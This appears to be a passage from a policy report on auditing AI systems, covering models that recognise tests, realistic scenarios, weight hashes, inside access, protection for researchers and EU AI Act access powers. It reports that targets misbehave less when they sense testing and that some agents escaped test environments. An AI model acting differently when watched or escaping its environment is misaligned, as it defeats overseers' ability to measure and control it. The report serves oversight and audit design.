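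A target's awareness that it is being tested could distort a result. Suppose an auditor agent runs 1,000 test conversations and the target mentions being tested in 100 of them. It misbehaves in 2% of those 100 and in 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 9.2%. Leaving out the 100 raises the estimate to 10%, but even that may be too low, because the target may have recognised many of the other 900 as tests without saying so. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, a clumsy scenario can both look like a test and fail to bring out the misbehaviour. A tester can check whether a suspected cue affects the target's behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without it.

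More realistic scenarios should reduce the problem. The UK institute collected records of models doing real tasks, then ran these tasks and its test scenarios through the standard version of Petri's software and an improved one. Since real and invented tasks use the same software, any remaining difference must come from the tasks. If a model can no longer tell real tasks from invented ones better than chance, the scenarios have passed a demanding check, though a different question or a newer model might still reveal a difference.

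Building scenarios from production data makes the opening of a conversation realistic, but the auditor still has to invent what happens after the target departs from the original record. Slater and colleagues gave auditor agents a real software project and found that real material doesn't reliably make the resulting scenarios more convincing. Production data also contains users' private information, which outside auditors may not be allowed to see.

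### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers every way of recognising a test, and each has a price:

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret random sample | Preparing answers in advance | Outsiders can't check the sample while it is in use |
| New sample for each audit | Reusing answers from an earlier audit | More labelling and noisier comparisons over time |
| Queries through ordinary accounts | Giving the auditor special treatment | Slow collection, and possible bans |
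| Committed model version | Switching models after the audit | A new check for every update |
| Realistic scenarios | Recognition by the model | Expert time and access to private data |
| Inside access | Hiding how the system handles test queries | Risk of leaks, and dependence on the company or the law |

Using fresh samples for each audit makes it harder to tell whether a lender has improved. With 100 applicants per group, each secret sample measures the gap between the groups with a standard error of about 7 points, so the change between two audits has a standard error of about 10. A fall in the gap from 20 points to 10 could easily be chance. Reusing the same applicants would remove much of that noise, but the lender may have identified them by then. The auditor can keep part of her sample unused for later, or pay for larger samples.

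Using ordinary accounts can be difficult outside a chat service. A lender may require identity documents from every applicant, and false applications could break the law. An auditor can sometimes recruit real applicants to share their results, but volunteers aren't a random sample.

The company can commit to a model version by publishing a hash of the weights. The hash will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, so the auditor can later verify that she has been given the same one. She also needs a test for model substitution, because the hash doesn't prove that customers get answers from the committed model. Cryptographic proofs could tie the answers to that model, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe such methods as more intrusive and technically restrictive, and say they have yet to be adopted.

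### Inside access and its risks

An auditor with access to the code that handles incoming queries can check whether some accounts get a different model. If she has the model's weights, she can test a copy on her own computers, where the company can't see her samples. Godinot and colleagues conclude from their results that regulators should get more than black-box access.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should have white-box access and also information about how the system was built and deployed, including the developer's own test results. This information would also help when the audited party recognises the test, because an auditor could compare her findings with incidents from real use.

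Developers have good reason to worry about handing over so much. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a developer can't take back a stolen copy. Training methods and customer records are also valuable to rivals. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor could, for example, run her analysis on the developer's premises, or through an interface that returns results without releasing the weights. Both arrangements protect the model better than giving her a copy, but they also let the developer watch her work.

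One form of inside access is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a workshop on the method. Topics included whether evaluators should see internal-only models and deployment logs, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. A long stay could help evaluators notice when tests get special treatment, but they may come to depend on the company's goodwill. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a separate system, still in development, for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

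*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access isn't enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can see and compare them.

### Protecting researchers whose queries look like attacks

An outside researcher who measures how easily a model breaks its rules has to send prompts that resemble misuse. Even harmless benchmarking can set off a monitor that looks for coordinated accounts. The researcher may lose her account halfway through a study or face a legal claim for breaking the terms of service. If companies ban the most persistent testers, published results will come disproportionately from people who stayed within the limits.

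A company could promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as limiting the number of queries, avoiding other people's data and reporting dangerous findings privately first. But to protect a researcher's account from a ban, the company would normally need to know which account is hers, and then it could recognise her tests.

An independent body could resolve this by holding the list of approved accounts. The company would flag accounts as usual, and the body would step in only before a permanent ban or a lawsuit. The researcher would stay hidden until a detector flagged her, and the company would keep its defences against everyone else. The body would have to verify researchers carefully, because attackers would want the same protection. The company might recognise a researcher after the body intervened, so she would need a new account for later tests.

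### The European Commission's power to demand access

Regulators can demand access to AI models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models to check whether a provider complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other means, including source code. The article doesn't extend these powers to outside researchers who start their own studies, who can only ask for access.

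Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must consider the experts' contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

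The ban on logging can keep the test samples secret, but the provider will still know it is being evaluated, because the Commission has to send it a decision that specifies the access and a deadline. Evaluators would therefore have reason to send some of the same samples through the public service and compare the answers.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it began with requests for information under Article 91. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can move on to an evaluation under Article 92.

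In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that information requests always come first and investigations are also possible. She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. None of these reports mentions an evaluation under Article 92. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that was still urging EU leaders in November to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

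The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing two leading models in September. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 only five months after it was first announced. Clubic presents this as an early use of Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties, and the power to request access for an evaluation is in Article 92. Anthropic also reportedly agreed in principle in June, before the Commission could enforce the rules, which suggests the arrangement was voluntary.

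The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its powers over models not yet on sale are disputed. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before release, so some experts think it doesn't cover the recent incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.
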